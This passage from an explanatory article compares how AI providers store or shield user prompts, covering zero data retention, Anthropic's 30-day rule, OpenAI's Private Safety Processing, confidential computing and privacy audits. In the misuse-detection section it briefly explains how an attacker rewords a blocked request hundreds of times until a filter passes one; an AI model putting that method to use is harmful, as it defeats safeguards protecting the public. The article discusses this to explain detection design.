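If a programmer at the clinic switched from ordinary requests to stored conversations, that text would lose its protection without the programmer breaking any rule. The documentation also describes a classifier's result as data derived from the text, and the control removes only the customer's content from the logs, so the result for a letter could apparently stay there.

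Zero data retention has always allowed software to examine the text. Durner, in *OpenAI Launch*, recorded OpenAI's original wording, under which prompts and replies "may still be run through our safety classifiers". A post by the consultancy Convective, *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, points to the word "personnel" in the current promise. OpenAI promises that its staff can't review the content, but its automated systems still process it.

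When OpenAI notifies a customer that a model no longer qualifies for zero data retention, one of two arrangements applies. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own servers and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, reserved for severe risks, OpenAI may keep and read content that its classifiers flag. The clinic would know about the change, but its patients would depend on the clinic to tell them.

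### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, and required every business using them to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and applied even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic said it would not train on the text and would log any human access to it.

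Businesses with zero-retention agreements could keep those agreements only by staying on older Claude models, and many declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. It was protecting the test rather than personal data, since a secret test loses its value if an AI company might hold a copy, whatever the company promises to do with it.

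According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if rivals didn't adopt it too.

OpenAI did not adopt it. On 19 August the company published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which reaffirmed zero retention for approved API customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI wrote in the post that some recent models had required customers to let a provider keep sensitive content. Axios identified the provider as Anthropic in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

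Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic was softening its rule. At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from those customers. Despite that title, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a default minimum retention of 30 days for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 24 November.

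### Why both companies want to compare requests

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should hold what users write, but they agree that some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of a set of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest someone is preparing a cyberattack. An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts, or use login details stolen from a respectable company. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts, which are hard to notice without a record of how the real customer normally behaves.

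Another method is to reword a blocked request until one version gets through. If a filter wrongly passes one version in 200, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of getting at least one through. A filter that deletes each request after judging it cannot detect the repeated attempts.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much text anyone needs to keep. To catch the rewording attack, a provider could count how often it blocks each account and store no words. But to connect innocent-looking questions from three accounts, it would need to remember something about their content. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something over time. Gogia thinks Anthropic wants enough content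 to investigate a case, while OpenAI is willing to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

### Moving the copies to the customer

Both replacements move the stored text from the provider to the customer. The table gives their state in late November 2026.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this | The customer's own cloud storage |
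| What the system stores | A rolling window of traffic | Exchanges that a classifier refers or that a sampling rule selects, for 30 days |
| Who learns of an alert | The customer, whose own staff investigate | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
| State | Due to arrive in phases from autumn; eligible customers can use zero retention meanwhile | Arriving in phases since 22 September |

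OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one. The documentation also explains which storage the customer has to set up. Anthropic gave few technical details when it announced its system, though it had published a technical paper on the June rule. DeepLearning.AI's article noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

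The two systems also have different weak points. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* stresses that alerts go to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them. This works if a criminal has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants to know, but it works badly if the person who receives the alert is planning the attack. OpenAI learns at least the type of activity and can suspend the account, but it has more difficulty recognising a false alarm without the text, so it relies on the customer to appeal by sharing the conversation.

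DeepLearning.AI's article makes the main objection to both systems, that hiding text from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. A program that looks for misuse has to read the text, even if the data is encrypted and the customer holds the keys. In a separate key-management service, OpenAI generates a key to encrypt the data, and a master key in the customer's own system protects that key. The customer can stop unlocking the data at any time, but the text has to be readable somewhere while the scanner works.

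Keeping the text in the customer's account lets the customer use audit logs to see when something reads it. Nobody outside Anthropic could see this when Anthropic held the records. But the model must also read every prompt to answer it, and that happens on the provider's side, so inspecting the customer's storage would not reveal whether the provider had kept a second copy.

The old zero-retention contract was better for patients in one way, because the clinic's requests left almost nothing behind. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI requires the clinic to keep some exchanges in the clinic's cloud storage for 30 days. The clinic already had the letters, so the added risk is modest, but someone who sues the clinic may now have more records to demand. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither company has said whether someone suing the AI provider could reach these records.

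None of this applies to personal accounts. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that Private Safety Processing does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, which never had zero retention.

### What an auditor could establish

Companies that sell to businesses often hire an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, a standard audit of how a company protects data. The stricter version, Type 2, tests whether the company's safeguards worked over several months. Usually only customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can read the report. Durner noted that OpenAI's SOC 2 audit covered the security criteria when the company introduced zero data retention. Confidentiality and privacy have separate criteria, so a company can pass the security part without an auditor testing whether it deletes chats on time. OpenAI may have widened the audit's scope since then.

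An audit of deletion would not be hard to design. An auditor could open 100 ordinary accounts, type a different invented phrase into each, delete the chats, and search the provider's databases, logs and backups for the phrases 31 days later. If a phrase turned up, the provider would have to explain it. If none did, that would be good evidence that the systems searched held no copies of the chats that day, but there could still be copies in a database that nobody had mentioned.

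In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. They are assessing its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, not what it stores. But the arrangement includes a secure workplace on site and rules for publishing results, so a company that accepts it has little reason to call an audit of deleted chats impractical.

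### How a server can prove what it is running

Confidential computing replaces some of the trust in a provider with trust in a chip. If a service used it for the woman's letter, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The server's processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment. It encrypts the memory of that area, so the provider's administrators and the rest of the machine's software can't read what is inside.
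2. The provider loads a program into the sealed area, and the chip computes a fingerprint of the program.
3. The program creates two matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the sealed area.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key. It uses a secret that the manufacturer built into it, so the woman's phone can tell that the report comes from a genuine chip. This is remote attestation.
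5. The phone looks up the fingerprint in a public log of software versions. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
6. If it is there, the phone locks the letter with the public key. The program unlocks it inside the sealed area, runs the model and sends back an encrypted reply.

Attestation proves which program received a user's message. Whether the program then erases the message depends on its code, so somebody has to study the published version. A public log of program versions stops a provider from showing researchers a program that erases messages while running a different one for a single user. The provider can add versions to a well-designed log but can't remove one without outsiders noticing.

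In principle, cryptography could protect data without the sealed chip, because some methods let a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. But *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system built on sealed hardware that anyone can buy, notes that these methods are still too slow for large language models.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can run it on a Mac and look for flaws, and pays them up to $1 million for finding any. Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, followed in 2025. In all three, the company has given up the ability to read requests in the ordinary course of business, which is a much stronger commitment than a privacy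 policy.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed Google's system, found that in some conditions the timing of traffic could help identify users whose internet addresses a relay was meant to hide. Google considered the risk low. NCC Group concluded that the design protected people's data well unless Google as a whole organisation decided otherwise. Trail of Bits, which reviewed Meta's system before launch, found that the server loaded one configuration file after the chip had computed the fingerprint. An insider could have used that file to add code without changing the fingerprint. Meta fixed the flaw.

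The chips' protections can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secrets that Intel's chips use to sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker forge a report for a program that was not in a sealed area. Chipmakers usually don't promise to prevent this kind of attack, because it requires physical access to the server. That is reasonable when the threat is a remote hacker, but less reassuring when users want protection from the provider, whose staff can physically reach the server.

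*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares these systems with end-to-end encrypted messaging, where the company carrying the messages can't read them. It concludes that they fall short because users must still trust the hardware maker, the outside firms that carry the traffic and the systems that monitor for abuse. Apple and Google also design at least some of the chips in their own systems, so part of the proof comes from the company the user wants to check.

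Other copies may also exist outside the sealed area. A service that offers chat history has to store it somewhere. If the model searches the web, the search engine receives the query. If the woman uses a website instead of a phone app, then each time she visits, the provider sends her browser the code that checks the server, and it could send a version that skips the check.

OpenAI began testing its own version of private inference on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes prompts that stay encrypted until they reach isolated hardware, which customers can verify. Only a small group of businesses has access, and OpenAI has given no date for a wider release. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on OpenAI's product page, adds that OpenAI had not announced a price.

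Combined with Private Safety Processing, this could answer the objection that a scanner has to read the text. The scanner could also run in the sealed area, and attestation would show that it sends out only a category and a severity. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues that the technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also lists open problems, including software updates and appeals. If nobody at the company can read a conversation, a user whom the scanner wrongly flags has to give up the conversation's privacy to clear their name.

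### Running the model at home

The check is simplest if the woman runs a model on her own computer. She can download it, disconnect from the internet and ask about her letter. If it still answers, the provider isn't involved. She should stay offline while she uses it, because the program around the model could otherwise send data to its maker. She would also have to delete its saved chats herself, including any in her computer's backups.

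If the model she can run isn't good enough, she could use a small one to mask personal details in the letter before sending it to a large one. The Privacy Filter that OpenAI used for Project Lily is freely available. It has 1.5 billion weights, but only 50 million are active at a time, so it needs far less computing power than a chatbot. OpenAI says it masks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, private dates and account numbers. It can miss some, but she can check the result before anything leaves her computer, whereas a provider's filter works on a copy she has already sent. Her diagnosis would remain in the text because the filter has no category for illness.

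### A sealed mode for sensitive conversations

Most people will do none of this, and they can't negotiate a contract either. Christakis proposes that consumer chatbots offer a Sealed Mode with a clear label such as "Health & Wellbeing". It would rule out using chats for training or advertising, keep any personalisation separate from the user's other chats, strictly limit storage and minimise human review. Encryption would enforce as much of this as possible, so users wouldn't have to rely on promises alone. Christakis doesn't prescribe a particular design, but argues for the mode on the grounds that chatbots invite people to confide in them, and that a warning not to share secrets shifts the responsibility onto the user.

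The obvious objection to a mode in which the provider can see almost nothing is that people planning a fraud or an attack would choose it. This concern led Anthropic to its 30-day rule. Labelling the mode for health use would not deter such people, and a question about how a virus spreads can come from a worried parent or from someone who intends harm.

Anthropic's rule suggests an answer, because it covers only the company's most capable models. Customers with zero-retention agreements could go on using earlier ones. Explaining a letter about blood thinners doesn't require a model that can hack into a bank, so a provider could run Sealed Mode on a model below the threshold at which it thinks 30 days of storage is necessary. The service could also refuse questions on dangerous topics and tell the user to ask them in an ordinary chat. Forrester reported that Anthropic can already block Fable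 5 from answering questions about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This would weaken the safety objection a good deal, but users' most sensitive questions would go to a model that isn't the provider's best, and some harmless medical questions would be refused. To use their strongest models, providers would need something like Private Safety Processing for individuals. The business version relies on the customer having its own storage and a security team to investigate alerts. A person at home has neither, so the sealed service would have to store the encrypted records and send the provider a narrow signal, and the user would have to trust the scanner's accuracy.

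Sealed Mode would also attract people in distress. With little human review, the provider might not notice that someone was in danger, though the chatbot could still urge the person to get help. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, the user's family might need the conversation as evidence, and strict deletion could destroy it. Letting users save a copy that only they can unlock would partly solve this, but the family might not have the key.

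OpenAI seems to want something similar for ordinary users eventually. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team building features to keep data private "even from OpenAI" in ChatGPT and future consumer devices. Faisal reports that the employee leading the November trial called it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone". As of early December, OpenAI had not announced a date for consumers, and the woman with the letter still had to choose between a temporary chat and a model on her own computer.
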